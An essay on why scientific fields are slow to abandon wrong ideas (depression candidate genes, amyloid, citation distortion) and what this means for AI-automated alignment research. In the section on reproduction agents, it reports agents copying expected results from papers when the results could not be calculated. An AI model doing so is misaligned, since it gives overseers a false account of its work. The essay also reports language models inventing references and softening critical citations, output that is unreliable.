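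A proper count of alignment papers by topic would have to include forum posts, where researchers publish much of their conceptual work. It would also have to classify papers by their framing, which probably requires people to read them. The results would be volatile because the numbers are small. If a field produced 1,000 papers a year, divided equally among ten directions, one group that published 30 extra papers would raise its direction's share from 10% to 12.6%. Readers could easily mistake that increase for a shift in the field's opinion.

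Automated research will make publication counts harder to interpret. If agents like those in Anthropic's August study wrote up every result, the number of papers on a topic would mostly reflect how much computing power companies had devoted to it. To learn whether researchers had changed their minds about an agenda, someone would have to record which directions they considered, which they rejected and why.

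## Historical cases of fields giving up wrong ideas

Publication counts show what researchers worked on, but not whether they were giving up a wrong idea. Histories of past errors are better evidence of that, although the errors people remember are not a fair sample. Errors that lasted a long time make better stories, which makes correction look slower than it usually is. Leaving out errors that nobody has noticed yet has the opposite effect. The cases are therefore more useful for learning what delays correction than for estimating how long it takes on average.

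### Why researchers hold on to a framework

The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework they take for granted, which he called a paradigm. When a result doesn't fit, they usually blame the experiment or set the problem aside. They consider changing frameworks only when such anomalies accumulate and a rival is available, and even then the two camps may disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving one. In the weak-to-strong example, a researcher would treat a low PGR as a puzzle to solve, not as evidence against measuring progress by PGR.

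The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this made science look less rational than it is. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, and a protective belt of secondary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

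Two problems in nineteenth-century astronomy show how hard it can be to tell at the time whether to defend a theory or give it up. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, so astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune where the calculations had placed it. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, who had made those calculations, reported that Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and he proposed another unseen planet. That planet did not exist. Newton's theory was at fault, as Einstein showed in 1915 with general relativity. Defending the theory was right in the first case and wrong in the second, and nobody could have known that without looking. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme may recover, as neural networks did after decades of neglect, so he offered no rule for when to abandon one.

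### After a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins out because its opponents eventually die. Several studies of scientific revolutions have found little sign that established scientists accept new theories more slowly than novices do. But influential people might still affect the ordinary work between revolutions. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They started with a list of 12,935 leading scientists and picked out the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They identified each scientist's narrow subfields with a program that matches papers by their words and subject keywords. They compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

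After a star scientist's death, former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Co-authors had accounted for about 11% of the papers, so in a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, their output would fall from 11 to about 9, while everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97.

The total number of papers hardly changed, but outsiders wrote more of them. Most of this growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and all of the increase was in papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield. The number of outsiders' papers among the most-cited 1% in biomedicine rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

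The stars apparently did not keep outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. After the stars died, outsiders' output rose by about 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars, but by only about 4% in the other stars' subfields. Surviving co-authors may have had more formal influence, since outsiders tended to enter less where the co-authors sat on grant panels or received much of the funding. Some of these differences could be due to chance.

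The new papers mostly added to existing ideas without overturning them, so the study doesn't show that the stars were wrong. The outsiders also published no more in total than before, so other subfields lost the work that these ones gained. But the study does show that one person's presence can affect a subfield's direction for years, even when that person blocks nobody. A respected alignment researcher could have the same effect on the people who direct agents.

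### When a field becomes very large

Automation could also slow correction by producing more papers than anyone can absorb. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject, they calculated the rank correlation between the lists of the 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next. The correlation is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a subject that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000.

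In the largest subjects, the most-cited papers received, on average, as many citations each year as the year before. Papers just outside the top 1% lost about 17% a year, and at that rate a paper's yearly citations would fall to less than a sixth of their original number after ten years. New papers in large subjects were also less likely than in small ones to displace the work they built on. By a measure based on whether later papers cite a new paper without citing its predecessors, 49% of papers were disruptive in subjects with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13% in subjects with 100,000.

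Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers understand new work by relating it to papers they already know, so authors present their work in those terms. Readers also divide their attention among new ideas, and none gets enough to spread gradually. Experienced scientists also cited the leading papers more as their fields grew, so newcomers learning from a fixed reading list can't fully explain the pattern. But the researchers could not rule out other causes, and stable citations do not imply stable beliefs, since people may keep citing a standard method or dataset long after they have changed their minds about the theory it was used to support.

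If the same relationship held for alignment research, and agents raised its output from 1,000 papers a year to 100,000, its leading papers would become much harder to displace. Agents can read far more than people, which might prevent the overload. But the models that Alemohammad and colleagues tested strongly preferred the same few papers even when they had only 30 to read, so models can concentrate on a few papers without being overloaded.

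### Genes for depression

A very large test eventually contradicted an entire literature on depression genes. In the 1990s, measuring a person's whole genome was too expensive, so researchers picked individual "candidate" genes that seemed biologically relevant. The most popular was SLC6A4, a reasonable choice given what people knew, because it affects how the brain recycles serotonin, a chemical that many antidepressants act on.

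The first results were promising, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent answers. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that a short version of one stretch of SLC6A4 made people more likely to become depressed after stressful events. This offered an explanation for the inconsistency, since studies that ignored stress might miss the variant's effect. Other researchers had cited their paper more than 8,000 times by mid-2018. Some researchers looked for other variants in the same genes. In Lakatos's terms, both responses kept the core assumption that a few common variants in these genes have sizeable effects, and adjusted only the protective belt around it.

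*The Genetics of Major Depression* reported that a search had found more than 1,500 articles on genetic associations with the illness by 2013. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, but few groups agreed. Pooling earlier studies gave statistically significant results for seven of 26 genes, which could look like modest progress.

The individual studies were far too small to reliably detect the effects of single genes. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed 103 studies of how candidate genes and environments interact in psychiatry, published from 2000 to 2009, and found a median of 345 participants. When researchers could later scan whole genomes, the strongest common variant they found for depression raised the odds of the illness by only about 4%. A study needs about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. A study of 345 would have about a 6% chance, and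 a variant with no effect would pass the same statistical test 5% of the time, so a positive result was almost no evidence of a real effect. Yet 96% of the first reports in the review were positive, compared with 27% of the attempts to repeat them. Journals were evidently publishing results very selectively.

In 2019, Border and colleagues tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often for depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people and an analysis registered in advance. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly related to depression than other genes. The researchers also found no sign that trauma or poverty brought out an effect. Defenders of the earlier work had blamed failed replications on crude measures of depression, so Border and colleagues simulated that problem. Even if half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma had been decided at random,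 they would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for the earlier studies to find.

The 2019 result came 28 years after the earliest studies in its count, and about two decades after critics first argued that failed replications meant the original findings were false. Many geneticists had changed methods well before then, when genome-wide measurement became cheap. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*, itself a candidate-gene study with no significant findings, cites the 2019 result in support of that change.

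Other researchers continued to study candidate genes for depression. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between FoxO1, A2M, and TGF-β1, Environmental Factors, and Major Depressive Disorder*, tested three more genes together with two environmental factors. Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression*, reviewed which candidate genes were associated with the illness. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder* found no link in a Pakistani population but recommended studying the same six genes in more detail. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* takes a middle position, describing interactions between genes and physical activity as biologically plausible but unlikely to be large and reliable for any single variant. A field can correct an error at its centre while work based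 on the error continues elsewhere, and automated researchers would read both the papers that correct the error and the papers that build on it.

Researchers corrected this error by searching the genome without first choosing which genes to test, and by using samples hundreds of times larger. More work of the same kind would not have corrected it, because ten times as many studies of 345 people would have produced about ten times as many false positives.

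### Amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

Researchers still disagree about the amyloid hypothesis, so it is unclear whether the field was right to persist with it. In 1984 George Glenner and Caine Wong isolated a protein fragment, now called amyloid beta, from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, where it forms clumps known as plaques. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that amyloid build-up starts the disease and causes the other damage, including the death of brain cells.

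The genetic evidence for amyloid's role in Alzheimer's is strong. People who inherit mutations that increase the production of harmful forms of amyloid develop the disease unusually early. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, and nearly all of them have plaques by age 40. In 2012 researchers in Iceland reported a rare variant of that gene that reduces amyloid production and protects against the disease. The candidate genes for depression never had such strong support.

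Drug trials went badly for much longer. Some patients who received an early amyloid vaccine still declined into severe dementia, even though autopsies found their brains almost free of plaques. Large trials of the antibodies bapineuzumab and solanezumab failed in 2012 and 2016. Drugs that block amyloid production also failed, and some made patients' thinking worse. Defenders replied that these drugs had removed too little amyloid, targeted the wrong form of it or reached patients too late. Critics regarded these replies as excuses. By Lakatos's standard, the replies would be worth something only if they led to a prediction that came true.

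Antibodies that clear plaques have, to some extent, slowed decline in people with Alzheimer's. Christopher van Dyck and colleagues reported in 2022 on a trial of one such antibody, lecanemab, in 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's. Over 18 months, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point dementia scale, compared with 1.66 on placebo, a 27% slower decline. In 2023 John Sims and colleagues reported similar results for another antibody, donanemab, in 1,736 people. Over 76 weeks, patients on donanemab lost 10.2 points on a 144-point scale of thinking and daily functioning, compared with 13.1 on placebo, a 22% slower decline. The US Food and Drug Administration approved both drugs.

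Both sides can cite these numbers. Defenders note that removing amyloid changed the course of the disease for the first time, 30 years after Hardy and Higgins's paper, and that the benefit may be larger if treatment starts before symptoms. Critics answer that patients and doctors may not notice a difference of 0.45 points, and that scans showed brain swelling in about 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab. They add that patients whose plaques the drugs had largely cleared still declined at roughly three quarters of the usual rate. That is hard to reconcile with amyloid driving the disease throughout, though amyloid could start a process that later continues without it.

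The dispute about the drugs is partly separate from the dispute about whether the field neglected other theories of Alzheimer's. Even if amyloid turns out to be a major cause, the field may have paid too little attention to other possible causes. The journalist Sharon Begley reported in 2019 that scientists with other theories had struggled for decades to get grants, publish in leading journals or find jobs. These accounts come from people who lost the competition for funds, and nobody can say how their theories would have fared with more support.

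Amyloid also had the advantage of being easy to measure. Once scans could detect plaques in living patients, a company could show within months that its drug removed them, whereas showing a benefit to memory took years. In 2021 the US regulator approved aducanumab mainly because it removed plaques, after two trials had given conflicting results on whether it helped patients. Its manufacturer stopped selling it in 2024. An alignment score such as PGR could have the same appeal, because agents can raise it quickly while the outcome it stands for remains uncertain.

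### Mathematics with automatic checking

Errors are much easier to expose in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, about a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, which show that a proposed statement is false, compared with about a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

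In mathematics, the closest equivalent to giving up a wrong idea is dropping a conjecture when someone finds a counterexample, though mathematicians don't always believe the conjectures they pose. Anyone can check a counterexample, so the field doesn't have to wait for a new generation or a grant panel's vote. Mistaken proofs don't last long either. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, 42% of which came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that there had already been three withdrawals and 14 repairs.

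Lean cannot check whether the formal statement of a problem matches what people meant by it. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the statements matched for the whole release. Some results are easy to check. For example, one paper proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spaced, all lie outside a certain region. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Deciding what to prove takes judgement when a problem is vaguely worded.

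People had supplied the problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 of them. Many other problems that AI solved came from a list that the mathematician Thomas Bloom compiled from Paul Erdős's work. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős had stated some of them ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved using Claude models in November 2026, dates from 1859. In these cases AI quickly settled whether human conjectures were true, but the conjectures still determined what it worked on.

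Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned that AI is using up good open problems faster than people replace them. Tao added that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now attract a huge AI effort to solve it first, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising directions secret. If alignment researchers did the same, fewer of their ideas would reach other people's AI agents through published papers.

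### Delays that automation should shorten

Some of what slowed correction in these cases, most clearly the time experiments took, would matter less to automated researchers. The lecanemab trial followed each patient for 18 months, so ten such trials in a row would take 15 years. In Anthropic's August study, each method had about 30 minutes of training, so ten in a row would take five hours. Much of alignment research on small models is similarly fast. But training a leading company's largest model takes far longer and costs far more, and experiments on systems that don't exist yet can't be run until those systems are built, however many agents are available.

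Careers should also matter less when agents do the research. An agent has no reputation to lose when a method fails and no rival to fear, and some agents in the August study dropped their first type of training when another scored better. But people still set the priorities for alignment research. A laboratory leader who has publicly backed an agenda has the same reasons as an eminent biologist to keep it going, and can now assign thousands of agents to it.

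Psychiatrists who had learned to study one gene at a time took years to retrain in the statistics for whole genomes. An AI agent can read a manual and start using a new method in its next session. This advantage is greatest for methods that are already well described. For an unfamiliar approach to alignment, agents would have few examples to learn from, and Epoch AI's test suggests they struggle to work out such methods for themselves.

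### Delays that may remain

Removing only some of these delays can increase the amount of work that depends on an error. Suppose a field needs ten years to correct a mistake, with four for experiments, three for researchers to retrain and three for funders to change their priorities. If agents make the first two stages 100 times faster, correction takes a little over three years. But if they also produce research 100 times faster, they will do about 300 years' worth of human work in that time, and any of it could depend on the mistake.

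Weak tests would cause this kind of delay, and alignment research has trouble avoiding them. Some of its tests give noisy results, as the small depression studies did, and many comparisons between agents rest on a single run. Running many automated replications could fix much of this. It would not help where the test measures the wrong thing, because repeating a trial of plaque removal a thousand times would show only that a drug removes plaques. Alignment also lacks safe ways to test whether a far more capable system is trustworthy, so a misleading measure might go uncorrected until people rely on it.

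Shared assumptions delayed correction in both medical cases, and outsiders brought much of the change that Azoulay and colleagues measured. Relying on copies of one model may leave a field with fewer outsiders. When developers replace a model, they have usually trained its successor on much of the same literature, so the change is more like a star's students taking over than newcomers arriving from another subfield. A model trained without the field's papers could serve as an outsider. Such a model may matter more for alignment than for a large science, because so much of alignment's literature comes from a fairly small community.

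Control of funds could delay correction more in alignment than it did in biology. The outsiders who entered a subfield after its star scientist died already had laboratories and could apply to the same public agencies for funding as everyone else. Outsiders who want to challenge an alignment agenda with automated research depend on a few companies for models and computing power, and some of those companies developed the agendas being challenged.

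## Studies of how errors travel through citations

Researchers seldom repeat the work they cite, so a mistake in one paper can reach many others before anyone notices. In the simplest case, a conclusion depends on a chain of results that must all be right. If there are 20 results and each is right with probability 0.95, they are all right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If checkers catch and fix four fifths of the errors, the chance that a given result is wrong falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all 20 are right rises to 82%. The conclusion is more likely to be true than these figures suggest, because many errors are harmless and a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails.

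A second checker who also catches 80% of errors would raise the 82% to 96%, but only if that checker does just as well on the errors the first one missed. Suppose instead that four fifths of errors are easy and any checker catches 95% of them, while the rest are hard and any checker catches 20%. Each checker still catches 80% of errors overall, but two together miss 13%, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. Ten checkers miss about 2%, compared with one in ten million if their misses were independent.

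Real AI checkers also tend to miss the same errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had eleven AI systems review them. The best system found 71, and all eleven together found 93. If the systems' misses had been independent, together they would almost certainly have found all 100. If planted errors resemble real ones, which Litvak could not establish, the best system would raise the chance that the 20-step chain stays correct from 36% to 75%, and all eleven would raise it to 93%.

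The seven errors that no system found were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. An assumption that a whole field takes for granted may also be hard to catch, because the paper contains no false sentence to find.

A conclusion is safer if researchers can reach it by several routes. With three separate 20-step routes, the chance that at least one is right at every step is 74%. If the three routes share their first ten steps, the chance falls to 56%. Adding more routes that share those steps could not raise it above 60%, which is the chance that the shared steps are all right. In research, the shared steps often include the framing of the problem.

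### How a claim about muscle disease became a fact

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces one claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that damages muscle, through 15 years of papers. The claim is that amyloid beta, the protein fragment known from Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them.

Greenberg searched an index of biomedical papers for any that might discuss the claim, examined 766, and found 242 with statements about it. For each statement, he recorded which papers the authors cited and whether each citation was supportive, neutral or critical. The result was a network of 675 citations. A colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

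Only ten papers contained data on whether the claim was true. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten. Nobody published a rebuttal of the contrary results, but other researchers rarely cited them, and their own authors mostly didn't either. Two of the six contrary papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones, so rivalry between laboratories cannot explain the pattern.

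Much of the claim's spread came through review articles. Four reviews by one research group, none of which contained new data, were part of 95% of all chains of supportive citations. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while critical ones reached only 21.

Later papers also presented a guess as fact. One paper had suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it to state without qualification that the deposits come before other damage. Twenty-seven papers made some version of this statement, and nine of their 37 supporting citations were to papers that did not mention the timing. Greenberg found similar distortions in eight of nine funded grant proposals, some of which used the claim to justify their funding requests.

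None of this shows that the claim is false, and because Greenberg studied only one claim, we can't tell from his figures how common such cases are. He also tested whether selective citation was enough to produce the imbalance. He simulated a version of the network in which everyone who made the claim also cited the contrary papers available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the most authoritative.

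Milder citation bias exists in other fields. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* reports that in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, papers that reported harm to health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that did not. Automated researchers could depend on summaries even more than the myositis researchers did. If the survey that Anthropic's agents shared in the August study had left out six contrary papers, an agent would have had to find them by searching on its own.

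### What happens after a result fails

Citations often leave out even contrary evidence that is relatively hard to overlook, such as a published failure to repeat a famous experiment. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three large projects that had repeated experiments in psychology, economics and general science journals. The papers that failed to replicate averaged 153 more citations than those that succeeded. The gap did not close after the projects published their results, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

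Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers apply lower standards to surprising results, though the data cannot confirm this. Experts who bet on the outcomes before the replications predicted them fairly well, so doubts about the papers existed but had not prevented their publication.

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, reached a more hopeful result with a larger sample. They compared the citations of 228 papers after a failed replication with the number expected from their earlier record. Citations fell by 14% on average, and the drop grew over time. The two studies are compatible, because a famous paper can lose citations and still have more than other papers. If the figures from both studies applied to the same papers, about three quarters of the expected citations would still appear without mentioning the failure (0.86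 × 0.88 = 0.76).

Retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, is a stronger signal. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that citations fall significantly after it. But those who still cite the paper seldom mention the retraction. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider reported in 2021 that only 5.4% of about 13,000 passages in biomedical papers that cited a paper after its retraction acknowledged the retraction.

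Retraction is also an imperfect guide to error. *Propagation of errors in citation networks* follows a 2012 *Nature* paper on cell death, which the journal retracted in 2014 after several groups could not reproduce it. Two later papers by unrelated researchers suggested that the original findings might have been right. An automated researcher that ignored every retracted result would sometimes discard a true one.

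Leaving most findings unchecked might not matter. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* simulates a science in which researchers mainly repeat the findings that attract the most interest. In psychology, nearly 40% of articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years, so errors in them have little chance to spread. This is a reason to check influential papers first. It is less reassuring about the papers a field is built on, since some of those failed to replicate and only 12% of citations to them acknowledged the failure.

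### Agreement among the same few people

The value of repeated confirmation depends on who provides it. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) checked 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity against a large set of experiments run by robots. A claim counted as replicated if the robots' results pointed in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

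Among effects that held up across laboratory conditions, claims with little published support, mostly from a single paper, replicated 19% more often than chance, compared with 45.5% for claims that about seven papers had confirmed. Danchev and colleagues looked more closely at 2,493 claims with support from several papers. For widely supported claims, the predicted chance of replication was about 45% higher when many separate teams had done the work than when a few scientists dominated it. When a few scientists dominated, widely supported claims were hardly more likely to replicate than claims supported by one paper.

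Two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% if they did not. Papers that shared an author usually shared methods and reading too, so the researchers could not fully separate these influences. Robust effects may also attract more teams. Still, a thousand agents built on one model, with the same starting code and the same survey, resemble the dominated community more than they resemble a thousand separate teams.

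### How language models cite

Neglected evidence comes to light partly because someone cites it to disagree with it. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models cite work to disagree with it as often as people do. They removed the citing sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models write replacements from the surrounding text. Another model then labelled each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or only mentioning it.

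People wrote contrasting citations 19% of the time, and the models 10.7% to 17.2% of the time. Where the human author had disagreed with a paper, the models wrote a supportive sentence in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. They turned support into disagreement in only 3.6% to 7.6% of cases. People's contrasting citations also tended to go to newer and less famous papers, so losing those citations would add to the models' shared preference for certain papers.

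The models had to cite from memory, and most of them, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, were old by late 2026. An agent that has just read two conflicting papers might report the conflict more faithfully. But an agent that writes its literature review largely from memory could repeat the pattern Greenberg found, in which people ignored the contrary data instead of arguing against it.

Fabricated references have drawn more attention. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an audit of 97.1 million references. About one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The auditors' software correctly judged 91% of the references in a test sample, according to *Fabricated citations*, but the auditors did not estimate how many fakes it missed.

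Other researchers report far higher numbers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. For biomedical papers, it estimates a rate of 0.27% of references, roughly 20 times what the audit implies. The higher estimate counts the rise in references that match no known work, which could include real works with badly garbled titles, while the audit probably missed some fakes. Both show a steep increase. Language models are the obvious explanation, but *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) points out that the audit does not prove they are the cause, since businesses that sell fake papers could also be responsible.

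AI papers also contain invented references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found them in nearly 300 papers from language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of papers affected rose from 0.28% to 2.59% in one year.

Invented references are probably less dangerous than uncritical ones, because anyone who looks for the paper will discover that it doesn't exist. A real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it is harder to catch, because someone has to read it. Automating the search for invented references still takes some care. In *GhostCite* (2026), language models asked to judge whether citations were valid were right only 38% of the time on average, worse than guessing. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Arnold, Camp and colleagues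 (2026) could confirm as invented only 30 of 464 suspicious references in computing education papers.

### Agents that repeat published analyses

Automation also makes old results much easier to check. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), the best existing agent tested correctly assessed whether a social science paper was reproducible only 21.4% of the time, and an improved agent managed 36.6%. A year later, in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two newer agents the data and code from 54 papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. Claude Code got 93.4% of them right and Codex 62.1%. The improvement is large, but it can't be measured exactly because the tests differ.

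Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to report that it was missing. Both agents always did this when they had only the available data and code, but they did worse when they could also read the paper.

| What the agent received | All tasks: Claude Code | All tasks: Codex | Impossible tasks: Claude Code | Impossible tasks: Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
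| Data and code | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, with a request to match the paper's results | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

*Correct answers, from Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues.*

Agents that knew the expected answer sometimes copied it from the paper instead of reporting that they could not calculate it. Ten tasks is a small sample, but a checker that behaves like this would certify the results that nobody can verify. The overall score went up, so it would not reveal the problem.

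Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, avoided this by hiding the results from their agents. The agents received the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers, with every number in the results tables blanked out, and had to write the analysis from scratch. For the three best agents, the direction of an effect matched the original 85% to 91% of the time. Most failures arose because the papers had not fully described their methods, a useful finding that would not have come from rerunning the original code.

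Both studies used papers whose results people had already reproduced, so they show that agents can confirm a correct calculation, but not how often agents would catch a wrong one. Reproducing a calculation also doesn't test the study's design. An agent that reanalysed one of the small depression-gene studies would have obtained the same false positive as the original researchers.

### Agents that look for mistakes

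In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for errors in 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, mostly in mathematics. Many were trivial, but 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, contained at least one that might affect how readers interpreted the results.

The researchers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes themselves and found that 263 were real, so about one alarm in six was false. The checker also found 60% of 90 errors that the researchers had planted in their own papers. By the earlier arithmetic, catching 60% of errors would raise the chance that all 20 steps in the chain are correct from 36% to 67%. Cheap, imperfect checking is therefore valuable, provided that people or agents fix the real errors it finds and don't change text that was flagged by mistake.

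Instructions also affect how many errors models find. Two weaker models in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found 12.1% of planted errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify each paper's claims. Companies that ask agents only for an ordinary review may get much less scrutiny than the agents could provide.

Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to ignore experimental design and other matters of judgement. This kept false alarms down, but it also means the checker would miss a flawed framing. For example, it would catch a miscalculated PGR but not a PGR that measured the wrong thing. Finding an error is also only part of correcting it, as the six myositis papers show. Agents could do better than people here if their search tools displayed every failed replication next to the original paper, so that no agent could cite the original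 without seeing the replication.

### A correction in alignment research

At least one correction within alignment research is well documented. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to tell from a language model's internal activity whether the model takes a statement to be true, without labelled examples. The method looks for a feature that gives opposite answers for a statement and its negation, since only one of the two can be true.

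A year later, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the same condition. In one experiment, they randomly added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each text. The method often detected which word they had added instead of whether the statement was true.

Farquhar and colleagues, from a different laboratory, found this weakness by designing a test that the method would fail if it was tracking something other than truth. Rerunning the original experiments would not have exposed it. Agents could run many such tests quickly once someone had thought of them.

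Researchers also continued in the same general direction after the correction. One of the baselines that Wen and colleagues gave their agents in 2026 still tries to draw out a model's knowledge without labels, although Farquhar and colleagues had expected later methods of this kind to meet the same difficulty. Either researchers have since found a way around it, or they have continued despite a serious objection.

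## Case histories of hardware and software deciding research

Researchers may also keep using a method because its code is available and runs fast on their machines. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that hardware and software have often decided which ideas succeed. When an idea fails because it suits neither, researchers may conclude that the idea itself does not work.

### Neural networks before graphics processors

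Hooker's main example is the neural network, whose central ideas are old. She dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. This procedure works out how to adjust each weight in a network to reduce its errors. Convolutional networks, which suit images, date from 1982, and researchers first combined them with backpropagation in 1989. Yet most of the field did not take deep networks seriously until about 2012, when AlexNet won an image-recognition contest.

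Much of the delay came from arithmetic. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications per example, and training repeats this for many layers and millions of examples. None of the 1,000 outputs depends on the others, so 1,000 simple processors could each calculate one at the same time. The general-purpose processors of the period worked through instructions mostly one after another and fetched numbers from memory through a single narrow channel. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, do many simple calculations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began to use them for neural networks. Hooker illustrates the difference with two experiments on recognising cats in images. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

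Software also made neural networks harder to work on than symbolic AI, then the mainstream approach. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers worked in LISP or Prolog, programming languages well suited to the logical rules of symbolic AI. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, so most people who studied them wrote their own low-level code. Convenient tools came later, including Matlab in 1992 and Torch, an early library for neural networks, in 2002.

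Hardware was probably not the only obstacle. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to test AlexNet, appeared only in 2009, and researchers had meanwhile found better ways to train deep networks. But the history shows that a field can neglect a good idea for decades without anyone refuting it. Engineers built several chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but the projects died because too few people would buy the chips. The delay ended after sales to video game players had funded a suitable chip.

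### Whether researchers should prefer what runs

It may be sensible to prefer ideas that suit the available hardware, because researchers can't learn much from a method that is too slow to test. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the hardware lottery double-edged because it can speed up progress by concentrating effort on approaches that already work, but can also delay ideas that don't fit the hardware. The argument for preferring ideas that fit is stronger in alignment, because the systems that need aligning run on the same chips, and a company is unlikely to adopt a safety method that makes its model ten times slower.

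Hooker replies that the case for this preference depends on the forecast behind it being right. Relying on specialised chips makes sense for someone who expects future breakthroughs to come from larger neural networks with more data. In 2020 she doubted this, pointing to shrinking returns from extra parameters and to the brain, which learns from far fewer examples and uses little energy. Larger neural networks have since done much better than those doubts suggested. We still don't know what other approaches would have achieved with chips designed for them, and Hooker acknowledges that this is hard to settle. Her modern example, an image-recognition design called the capsule network, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors and very badly on GPUs, but it might have failed even on suitable hardware.

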